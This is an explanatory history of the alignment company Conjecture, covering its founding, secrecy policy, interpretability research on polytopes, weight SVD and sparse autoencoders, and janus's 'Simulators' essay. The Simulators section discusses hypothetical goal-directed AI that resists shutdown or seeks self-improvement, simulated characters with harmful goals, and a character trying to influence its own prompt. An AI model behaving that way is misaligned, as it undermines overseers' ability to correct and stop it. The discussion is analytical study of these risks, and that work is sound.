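# Conjecture's move from simulator research to cognitive emulation and policy advocacy

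## Who founded Conjecture, and what it set out to do

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022, with Leahy as chief executive. In its first year, its researchers studied the internal workings of neural networks and developed an account of language models as "simulators", systems that can continue a text as many different characters would. In February 2023 the company adopted another plan, cognitive emulation, to build AI that reasons in human-like steps that people can follow. Its leaders also worked increasingly on policy advocacy. Leahy announced in March 2026 that the company was closing. Its history bears on why a popular idea about language models lost the salaries, staff time and computing power behind it.

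### Alignment and language models

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that does well on whatever its developers measured while pursuing something they never wanted. The alignment problem is how to prevent this, especially in systems so capable that people could no longer notice or correct the error. Most of the people in this history worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and about the superintelligence that might follow it.

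A GPT-like model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The name comes from OpenAI's GPT series, whose third model, GPT-3, appeared in 2020.

Developers first train such a model by self-supervised learning. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that really came next more probable. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it and developers can use enormous quantities. A model with only this training is called a base model. It will continue a news report from the opening, but it may respond to a question with either an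 answer or more questions, because plenty of text on the internet consists of lists of questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further stage of training. Usually, people compare several of the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second network to predict those preferences, then train the language model further, using the prediction as its reward. The resulting model behaves much more like an assistant with a steady manner. Conjecture's simulator work started from the earlier, self-supervised stage. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) places the "Simulators" essay among the company's projects on understanding models that learn by self-supervision.

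### From EleutherAI to a company

The founders' experience with base models came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that Leahy, Black and Leo Gao started on a Discord chat server in July 2020. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 for others to download, and the volunteers wanted an open equivalent. They put together a large training dataset, the Pile, and then released GPT-Neo in March 2021, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with twenty billion parameters, in February 2022. Cloud companies lent them the computing power. Conjecture's *Our Story*, an undated history on the company's website, describes GPT-J and GPT-NeoX as the largest open-source language models of their time.

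People at EleutherAI also discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and its open format made this awkward. A volunteer who stumbled on a way to train networks faster had no obvious place to discuss it privately. The founders wanted an organisation that could direct people and money towards a chosen aim and keep some things confidential. They later gave this as a major reason for starting a company rather than buying EleutherAI more computing power. The two organisations stayed separate, and EleutherAI continued to work openly. Conjecture decided not to release its models by default, but allowed for exceptions.

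The company began with the three founders and five early employees. When it announced itself on 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) described founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni, along with previously independent researchers such as Adam Shimi. It named these investors:

- Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, a technology investor
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
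- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had been on OpenAI's founding team
- Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

There were others whom the announcement left out.

*Our Story* may not reliably show what the founders had in mind in 2022. In it, the company says it set out to solve the "control problem" and compares itself to the Wright brothers, who worked out how to steer and land a glider safely before they worried about a powerful engine. In this comparison, language models are the engines and cognitive emulation is the aircraft. But cognitive emulation became the main plan only in 2023, so the company seems to have fitted its founding story, at least in part, to a later strategy. The story also leaves out simulators, which headed the list of research directions at the launch.

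### Why a for-profit company

Most alignment research outside the large AI laboratories ran on grants. Conjecture's founders considered other forms and settled on a for-profit company that sold products. They expected products to attract investors, and they reasoned that a company with many interested investors could choose those who supported its mission. That backing would let it promise alignment researchers several years of security to develop their ideas. The founders also kept complete control of the company to guard against investors who might come to care more about the products than the research.

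The argument had a weakness from the start, because salaries for open-ended research were supposed to come from products that nobody had begun to build. By November 2022, Conjecture had only recently begun to build a product team, and it conceded that it should probably have started sooner. It was also preparing a separate brand for the products, Lemma Labs. The company later ran into money troubles.

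The plan was also open to an obvious objection from within the alignment field, because selling AI products gives a company a reason to make its AI more capable, and many alignment researchers, including the founders, thought capabilities were already advancing too fast. Conjecture responded in April by promising to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", and in November it repeated that it would not build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of its products.

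The promise barred Conjecture from being the first to advance the state of the art, but allowed it to build a stronger model whenever another laboratory released one. That was a real restriction for a company with products to sell. However, a team can discover a faster way to train networks while working with models well behind the frontier, and if the discovery gets out, everyone's models improve. Conjecture tried to prevent such leaks through secrecy.

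### Three strands of research

Conjecture described its field as prosaic alignment, the attempt to align systems built with roughly the machine-learning methods already in use. Its founders expected AGI soon and thought the first one would probably come from modern machine learning. They generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks will keep becoming more capable as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. They felt closest to Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory. They also saw several overlaps with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but planned to put more weight on conceptual work.

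The agenda had three initial directions, and Conjecture warned that it was still changing.

Conjecture's first research aim was to develop new frames for reasoning about large language models. It proposed treating GPT-like models as simulators rather than as agents with goals, the more familiar picture of AI. It called the coherent text processes they simulate simulacra. If the model is a simulator, a character in its text may have goals even though the model has none. Conjecture hoped this framing would offer a different perspective on alignment that would raise different questions, and a high-level picture of how language models would scale and affect the development of AGI. By April, it had a preliminary blog post, with a series to follow.

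The second direction was scalable mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations. Much of the existing work traced small circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable operation. Conjecture wanted methods that would still be usable on models with many billions of parameters. Its examples were finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, training a language model to label another network's neurons, and working out the algorithms by which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

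The third was the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture planned to map the different approaches to the problem, translate between them, and revisit ideas that researchers had perhaps dropped too early. It also wanted to host independent conceptual researchers who had their own funding, and to run an incubator for new ones, with Shimi in charge.

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, a reference entry on the forum where much of the alignment field publishes, lists the same three directions. Simulator research was therefore only part of the company's purpose, even at the start. Interpretability was meant to provide tools for carrying out alignment proposals on real networks, and one can check whether a tool works. The simulator strand offered a better way of thinking, which is much harder to check, and that difference matters when a company decides what to fund. The launch post gave no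 budget or headcount for any of the three, so it provides no way to compare their initial size.

### What the company kept secret

In its April announcement, Conjecture said it would disclose nothing by default and would review every publication internally. It published the details in July in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), omitting only its security arrangements. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. Conjecture used the word narrowly, for knowledge that would speed up the arrival of AGI, and expected some of its own alignment research to produce such knowledge as a by-product.

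The clearest cases were code, techniques or theories that make networks train faster. The policy also barred employees from letting outsiders know that Conjecture had used, or was interested in using, even a published technique to train networks faster, since the attention might lead others to it. The policy did not cover matters that were merely embarrassing.

Every project had one of three levels of secrecy. A secret project was open only to individuals on a written list, who could include outsiders. A private project was open to a looser group, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood, and nobody could write about it on a forum or in a paper. A public project was open to everyone. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to all secret and private projects, and Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line for the role, in that order. Employees on a secret project could tell colleagues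 only that they were on one.

Conjecture justified the walls between colleagues with a small calculation. Suppose each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then thirty people all keep them with probability *p* to the power of thirty:

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all thirty do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

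Real leaks are surely not independent, but the direction of the argument holds.

Keeping a project secret was far easier than disclosing it. Any new project, conceptual or technical, that could conceivably advance capabilities began as secret. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Every member of a project and the coordinator had to agree before it could move from secret to private. Making it public required every member to agree again, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for that role. Any employee who leaked deliberately, including a founder, would be fired immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would.

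The company knew that secrecy would be hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues, and their conversations would normally include work. The company suggested that everyone have at least one project that was not secret, but did not guarantee this.

Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account, and hoped other organisations would adopt something similar. By November many had expressed support, and Conjecture knew of one that had privately committed to a comparable policy, but none had done so publicly.

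The policy makes the later research harder to judge. When Conjecture stopped publishing on a topic, it may have ended the work or continued it among a restricted list of people. The published work is also a skewed sample, because Conjecture would have withheld an interpretability result good enough to show how to improve a network. The company preferred to share sensitive information by word of mouth, so there may be little on paper even now. Outsiders also had no good way to check its promise about the capabilities frontier, because it would not discuss its training methods.

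Still, the gap is easy to exaggerate. LessWrong has 59 posts under the company's tag, some by outsiders. When Conjecture reviewed its own work in November 2022, it was blunt about how little progress it had made on alignment, which it probably would not have been if it were withholding a major alignment result. The policy leaves more doubt about how the company divided its staff and computing power among projects, which would best show when support for the simulator work began to fall.

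### Main dates

- April 2022: Conjecture announces its founding and its three research directions.
- September 2022: the essay "Simulators" appears.
- November 2022: the company publishes a retrospective on its first eight months.
- February 2023: Leahy and Alfour propose cognitive emulation.
- December 2024: Conjecture publishes a roadmap for "cognitive software", its later name for AI built from parts that people can inspect.
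- March 2026: Leahy announces that the company's chapter is closing.

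## Interpretability research in 2022: polytopes, weight matrices and sparse autoencoders

In three of its interpretability publications from 2022, Conjecture looked for the right units for describing a neural network. A trained network is a mass of unlabelled numbers, without the named functions and variables that make ordinary software readable, so anyone who wants to explain it must first decide which numbers belong together. Researchers at the company tried regions of the network's activity, directions in its weights, and finally features that a second network had learned to pick out. The paper on regions had eleven authors, including all three of the company's founders.

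### Why single neurons are hard to read

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. One simple activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of a layer's neurons are its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

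The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and see what they have in common. Sometimes they share a clear feature, such as a curve in an image. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) showed one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. Another, in OpenAI's language model GPT2-medium, responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

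When such a neuron is active, an investigator cannot tell which of its meanings applies. The ambiguity grows when she traces a computation through several neurons. If three connected neurons have three meanings each, she has 27 combinations to consider, and real circuits are larger.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. The network can give each feature its own direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of neurons. Directions at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* of them. To represent more features, the network has to use directions that overlap.

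For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so the next layer receives the correct values for all three features. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead. So superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small artificial models in 2022. It makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because each neuron takes part in several features.

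### The polytope lens

Describing a network by directions avoids some of this, but leaves out much of what the activation functions do. Doubling a layer's activations would not change the top answer in a purely linear network, but in a real one it can switch later neurons on or off and so change what the network computes. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations from a picture of a cougar, the classifier started to label it a cheetah.

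They proposed to describe networks by regions within which no neuron switches on or off. A very small network shows the idea:

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Its two neurons divide the plane of possible inputs into four regions:

| Region | Neurons on (1) or off (0) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ both negative | 00 | 0 |
| x₁ positive, x₂ negative | 10 | x₁ |
| x₁ negative, x₂ positive | 01 | x₂ |
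| x₁ and x₂ both positive | 11 | x₁ + x₂ |

Within each region, the network applies a single affine map, multiplying the inputs by fixed numbers and adding a fixed constant, which is zero here. All the complexity comes from crossing between regions. The string of ones and zeros is the region's spline code, and the number of positions where two codes differ is their Hamming distance. Regions 10 and 11 share a border and differ by one neuron, so their maps are fairly similar. Regions 10 and 01 differ by two neurons.

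When a neuron has a bias, the size of the input matters as well as its direction. If the second neuron is changed to ReLU(x₂ − 1), it stays off for the input (1, 0.5), and the output is 1. Multiplying the input by four gives (4, 2), which has the same direction but switches the second neuron on, so the output is 5 instead of 4.

In a larger network, *N* neurons in the first layer can create up to 2 to the power of *N* regions, and later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. The regions are convex polytopes, which are like polygons without dents but can have many dimensions. This geometry was already known. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), for example, proves that all inputs with the same pattern of neuron states form a convex polytope. Black and colleagues proposed that a group of neighbouring polytopes could serve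 as a unit of meaning, and tested this on InceptionV1 and GPT2-small.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" had no numerical score for polysemanticity. The researchers used a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to group similar activations, then judged whether the images or text in each group had one meaning. Most groups did, including some in InceptionV1 that contained particular types of animal and some in GPT2-small that contained DNA sequences or descriptions of specific emotions. Grouping by spline code also produced groups with one meaning, such as different terms for patients in medical trials, even though the code discards the exact size of every activation.

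This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, as the paper acknowledges, because almost any method that groups nearby points will put similar inputs together. The paper also reports a test that went partly against the polytope view. It used 64 directions extracted from layer 4 of GPT2-small by non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data as sums of a few non-negative patterns. On a strong version of the polytope view, even these directions should change meaning between polytopes. They mostly did not, although individual neurons were still highly polysemantic.

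The best evidence came from the density of boundaries between pairs of images, which the team calculated by dividing the Hamming distance between the images' spline codes by the ordinary distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but very unlikely to be chance (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output. It was absent in an untrained network, so it came from training and not simply from the geometry of ReLU networks.

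The team also expected the predicted class to change where a scaled activation crossed a dense band of boundaries. They found a dense band about halfway between the original activation and zero, and again the untrained network had none. But when they scaled activations up, the class often changed in places with few boundaries. Polytopes seemed to show how far one could shrink an activation, but not how far one could enlarge it, before its direction lost its meaning.

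"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" gave researchers a way to label the region around any activation in a large image classifier, group inputs by those labels and measure how much neurons switched on or off between two inputs. They still could not break the network down into features they could understand separately, and the paper left open whether the gains justified the extra complexity. The method fitted language models less well. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries between regions, and the paper did not work out how to treat attention, where activations multiply each other.

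### Reading the weight matrices

In November 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, who had both helped write the polytope paper, published a post that returned to studying directions. They looked for directions in the weights, which stay fixed after training, so the method needed no input data.

GPT models are transformers, networks in which each token has a vector that passes through a series of blocks. The path of these vectors is called the residual stream, and each block reads from it and adds to it. A block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. At the end, the model multiplies the vector by a de-embedding matrix, which yields a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

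The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the number s, and writes the result along the direction u. The v directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the u directions. The numbers s are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. For example, the matrix that turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂) has the two axes as its singular vectors, with singular values 3 and 1. A matrix acts most strongly along its first few singular vectors.

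Millidge and Black took the singular vectors that had the same length as the residual stream and multiplied each by the de-embedding matrix, as if it were the model's final output. They listed the highest-scoring tokens for each vector. One attention head in layer 22 of GPT2-medium gave lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had a direction with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. They found no themes when they tried the method on random matrices, so the vocabulary alone was not producing them.

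To find out how common such themes were, they first spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, 40 for each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT2-medium. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions with several clear themes. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and most directions up to about layer 5 were uninterpretable.

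They then automated the labelling with GPT-3. One prompt asked the model to name a theme for each list or report that there was none, and another asked it to check the answer. A direction counted only if the check confirmed the theme. Among the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models, the share that counted often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones.

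The trend with depth is more believable than the percentages. GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The example prompt also wrongly described a list as mostly prepositions when only five of its fifteen entries were. In the hand labels, the first direction was usually meaningless and the later ones became less readable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. Davis Brown, who had studied the weights of vision models in a similar way, also found the top direction systematically less interpretable, which supports the hand labels over GPT-3's for that direction.

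The post's most practical result was a way to edit the model by removing a direction from a matrix, which is done by subtracting the direction's term, s·u·vᵀ. Removing the fire direction made the model less likely to answer "fire" to a prompt that called for it, and had a much larger effect than removing other directions from the same head. Removing the ice direction made "fire" more likely. These results are better evidence than a coherent list of words because they show that the directions affect the model's output. But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other layers performed much of the same computation.

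A researcher could now scan a model's weights for a concept by entering related words, and could remove a matching direction without further training. The method still had serious limits:

- It cannot find more directions than the matrix has independent dimensions. That is 64 for the attention matrices in GPT2-medium, so it must miss many features if they are in superposition.
- It does not show which directions are active for a given input.
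- It worked poorly on the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to.
- When two singular values are nearly equal, small disturbances can mix their directions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a later software tool for the method, comes with a warning that results can differ between devices.

The post was also hard to reconcile with the polytope paper, which had argued that directions alone were not enough. When a reader pointed this out, the team replied that it was not committed to either view and was trying many perspectives. That was reasonable for such a young field, but it meant Conjecture had no settled account of what it was looking for.

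### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's December 2022 post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, addressed superposition directly. In it, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge asked whether one could recover a layer's features from its activations, even when there were more features than dimensions.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) gives a simple version of the problem, in which the features are the three axes of ordinary space and every data point combines at most two of them. All the points then lie on three planes. The task is to find the axes, which are the lines where the planes meet, from the points alone. This is possible because no point combines all three features.

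An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Conjecture's version first turned the activations x into a list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Wx + b). It then rebuilt the activations as Dc, where each column of the matrix D, the dictionary, was a possible feature direction. Training minimised this loss:

loss = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

Here *h* is the number of dimensions in the input and *J* the number of directions in the dictionary. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, with strength α. It favors explanations that use few directions, because without it the autoencoder could rebuild the input from many arbitrary ones. The dictionary's columns all had to have length 1, since tiny coefficients and very long columns could otherwise have made the penalty negligible.

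Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team made artificial data from features they chose themselves. These features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point combined an average of about five features, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

The team scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature, one finds the most similar direction in the dictionary, and then averages these best matches:

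MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

where *G* is the number of true features F. A perfect score is 1. Unrelated random directions would score around 0.2 here, because the best of 512 chance matches is never very bad.

The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries from the right size to eight times too large, which slightly surprised the team. If α was too low, the autoencoder could find the wrong features and still reproduce its input well, so a low reconstruction error did not prove success. Larger dictionaries also needed a larger α, partly because the team divided the penalty by *J*, which weakens it as the dictionary grows, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly".

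The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. A reader gave the example of reconstructing the number 2 when the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess. The best guess is then 1.5, because a larger guess would add more to the penalty than it would take off the squared error.

Real activations were much harder to work with than artificial data. The team trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text and applied autoencoders to its MLP layers. They had no true features to compare against, so they relied on signs that had worked on the artificial data. A dictionary with too many directions should contain some that never activate, and two dictionaries of adequate size should largely agree with each other. Even with 102,400 directions, none stayed inactive, and the agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4.

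The team suggested that the model might have more than 100,000 features in superposition, but also that noise or insufficient training could explain the result. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had been trained too briefly, and regretted publishing the figure because people read too much into it. The report also didn't include an untrained language model for comparison, as the polytope paper had done with its image classifier. This comparison would have been useful because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models.

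In January and February 2023 the team tried a far smaller model, with 64 neurons in each MLP layer, and presented the results in the slides *Minor sparse coding update*. This time the measurements looked much more like those from the artificial data. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), the accompanying post, gave a very tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features in one layer, about 600 of them easy to label, including one that activated on the full stop after "Mr".

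The team also worried about cost. If the 100,000 figure was roughly right, extracting the features of a very large model might cost more than training it, so the team considered building models without superposition as well. Cost is still a problem, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes singular vectors as an alternative that needs no extra training.

Sparse coding was decades old, and researchers had already proved that penalties of this kind could recover hidden features under certain conditions. The December 2022 work gave researchers evidence that a very simple network could recover them, along with settings to start from and a test with known answers. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reports an outside replication of the artificial-data result, using public code instead of Conjecture's proprietary code. Within a year, Anthropic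 and a group that included Sharkey were using the method on language models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published that group's work as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

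## The 2022 essay "Simulators" and its critics

A Conjecture researcher who writes under the name janus asked what kind of AI a neural network was as a whole, while the company's interpretability researchers looked for the right units inside one. janus published the answer on 2 September 2022 in *Simulators*, a long essay based on work done at Conjecture, according to a note at the top. janus planned it as the first post in a sequence but did not know how many would follow. GPT-3 wrote a few of the paragraphs from an early outline, which janus had given it hoping to avoid writing the post by hand.

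### The neglected limit

janus began with a gap in the field's thinking. Alignment researchers had spent years asking what would happen if reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect rewards, worked extremely well. Hardly anyone had asked the same about text prediction, although the technique was old. The mathematician Claude Shannon produced text from letter statistics in 1948, and in 2015 Andrej Karpathy trained small networks to write mock Shakespeare one character at a time. In 2016 researchers at Google Brain published a paper called "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", in which they valued better models mainly for improving tasks such as speech recognition and translation. janus had trained networks like Karpathy's without wondering what would happen if they kept improving. When janus later asked Karpathy whether he had wondered, he said no.

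The limit matters because people write down arguments, plans, computer code and conversations, and a model that kept getting better at predicting unseen text would have to pick up the patterns behind all of these. A person could then talk to it by adding lines to its prompt. janus thought such a model might be AGI, or something developers could turn into AGI with little extra work, but acknowledged that training might never get that far.

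The alignment theory of the time had grown up around a different picture, a very capable system whose behaviour all flows from a goal. janus gave three reasons for that focus:

- There were theoretical arguments that such systems would be dangerous.
- Reinforcement learning, which tends to produce them, looked like the way to AGI.
- They would be useful enough that somebody would build them.

janus still found the theoretical arguments compelling. GPT-3 had weakened the other two reasons, because the most impressive AI of 2022 came from self-supervised learning.

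### Agents, oracles, tools and clones

With reinforcement learning, one can usually treat the trained network and the agent, meaning here a system that acts to achieve a goal, as the same thing. janus's main point about agency was that one can't do this with GPT. GPT can write as if it were an agent. Given a prompt about a smuggler with a load of radioactive material, it will work out whom to bribe and how to cross the border. But these goals are the smuggler's. The same network will just as readily write the official who stops him, or both of them in one scene, and it will end the scene at a point that suits the story.

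janus argued against treating GPT as an agent whose single goal is to predict text well. Such an agent would steer towards text that was easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist being shut down, since these steps help with nearly any goal (a tendency known as instrumental convergence). GPT's training rewards none of this behaviour. The training text is also a poor guide to any one goal, because the people who wrote it wanted different things and often pursued them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not steps towards any goal.

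janus thought that researchers who treated GPT as an oracle, an AI built to give true answers, would keep underestimating it. GPT is trained to produce realistic text, and realistic text includes people's mistakes. janus quoted a Reddit user who got the correct answer out of a model by telling it to simulate a much smarter version of itself. If rewording a prompt can do that, a poor test score may only mean that the prompt was poor. janus also thought these researchers would tend to ask for an answer in one step, even though the model can reason in several steps if its output is added to the prompt.

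janus dealt more quickly with tools, which do one specific task, and genies, which carry out commands. GPT can behave like either. OpenAI had already tuned models to follow instructions, but janus regarded instruction-following as one pattern among the many that people's writing contains.

Behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy a demonstrator, comes closest. janus accepted that GPT does this but thought the term misleading, partly because it suggests a single demonstrator. Most prompts people give GPT never occurred in its training text, but it continues them by using what it has learned about language to describe situations that nobody has described before. The term also suggests that the copy can't outdo the original. As a counterexample, janus cited Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act by predicting sequences, and claimed that it matched the best results in its field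 after training on random behaviour.

That claim was wrong. A researcher who had tested Decision Transformer commented on *Simulators* that the original paper used random data only in a toy example. In the researcher's own tests, the model performed 4% as well when trained on random data as when trained on expert data. janus thanked the researcher and promised a correction, but the sentence is still in the essay. The general point doesn't depend on the claim, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's later argument about prediction shows.

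### What the training loss rewards

janus's alternative starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a GPT-like model it is the expected negative log probability of the next token:

L = E[−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

Here xₜ is the token that came next, p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the earlier tokens, and E is the average over the training text. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token given 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6.

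An illustration, which is not the essay's own, shows what this encourages. Suppose a text has two possible authors, A and B, each equally likely at the start. The first sentence has a likelihood of 0.08 if A is writing and 0.02 if B is. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. These have to add up to 1, so dividing each by 0.05 gives new weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Now suppose A would write "rain" next with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.1. The model should give "rain" a probability of

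0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If "rain" really does follow 74% of the time in such cases, the average loss depends on the model's forecast like this:

| Probability the model gives "rain" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.74 | 0.573 |
| 0.90 | 0.677 |
| 0.99 | 1.205 |

A model that treated A as certainly the author, and so forecast 0.9, would have a higher average loss than one that also gave some probability to B. More generally, if q is the true distribution of the next token, the average loss equals the uncertainty in q, which no model can remove, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match q exactly. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. It rewards calibration, which means giving a probability of 74% to things that happen 74% of the time.

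The loss does not reward any outcome in the world. The training text already exists, and the algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual token in that text. It does not add the model's guesses to the text, send them to anyone or check what they lead to. The loss therefore does not reward a forecast for making later text easier to predict if somebody acted on it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system's actions usually affect what happens next, and training can favour an action because of its later results.

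janus called accurate prediction of this kind the simulation objective. The strict version leaves out generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such a network can avoid whatever it does badly. janus's example was one that drew anime characters and always posed them so that their hands were out of sight. A model trained on the loss above has no such escape, because it has to give a probability to whatever token comes next.

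### Simulators, simulacra and prediction orthogonality

A predictor becomes a simulator when a program samples from it repeatedly. In the illustration, the program has a 0.74 probability of drawing "rain". If it does, the weights move to about 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B, and the rest of the text will probably read like A's work. If it draws another word, B becomes the more likely author, at 0.69. A few random draws can therefore produce a recognisable author that neither the user nor the network picked.

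janus compared the network to the laws of physics. They apply everywhere and want nothing, but they govern animals that want a great deal. In the same way, the network is a fixed rule for continuing text, and the characters and processes that appear when it runs are simulacra. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, although they governed every movement of the pen. janus thought that people made just this mistake when they said that "GPT" had got a question wrong, since another prompt might produce a character who got it right.

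The word "simulator" also had to suggest the right things to readers. janus tested this by giving a GPT model short definitions of the older categories and having it define a simulator. The model wrote that a simulator aims only at realism but may generate agents and oracles along the way. janus considered this definition good but incomplete, and added that a simulation also has to develop over time.

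The essay's most definite theoretical claim is the prediction orthogonality thesis. The older orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any intelligence could have nearly any goal. janus's version is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own limit. A better predictor need not produce more capable characters. If the text so far records a weak chess player's games, a stronger model should reproduce the player's blunders more faithfully. So lower loss doesn't by itself make the network or its characters better at pursuing goals.

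### What the essay claimed about safety

janus made a limited claim about safety. Prediction training gives a network no direct reason to control its prompts, protect its characters or prevent anyone from turning it off. People can start a goal-directed process by writing a prompt and stop it by ending the text. janus thought this might leave more room for safe designs than the older theory had allowed.

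"Simulators" does not claim that such a model would be harmless. A simulacrum can have bad goals and the skill to pursue them, and janus wrote that a model acts on the world mainly through its simulacra. janus also endorsed another writer's argument that even a model that doesn't care about consequences can produce what is, in effect, the output of an agent that kills people. In a footnote, janus acknowledged that a character who understood its situation might try to influence the prompt.

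All this depends on the network being inner-aligned, meaning that training has produced something that does what the loss rewards, and not something else that happened to score well. janus writes that "GPT, insofar as it is inner-aligned, is a simulator". The essay contains no evidence that any model meets this condition. Near the end, janus lists it among the open questions, asks how to test it, and warns that prediction orthogonality might fail without it. In another footnote, janus concedes that the training could encourage goal-directed computation inside the network, even if nothing rewards the network for the effects of its output.

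Many readers dropped the condition. Scott Alexander wrote on his popular blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2023 that GPT was not an agent and that nobody expected it to become one, however good it got at prediction. This was a forecast about future networks, a question janus had left open. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported in the comments on *Simulators* that people had used the essay to rule out situational awareness in base models, meaning a model's grasp of what it is and how people are using it. Others had concluded that language models could never be better than humans at various tasks, which contradicts what janus wrote about behaviour cloning.

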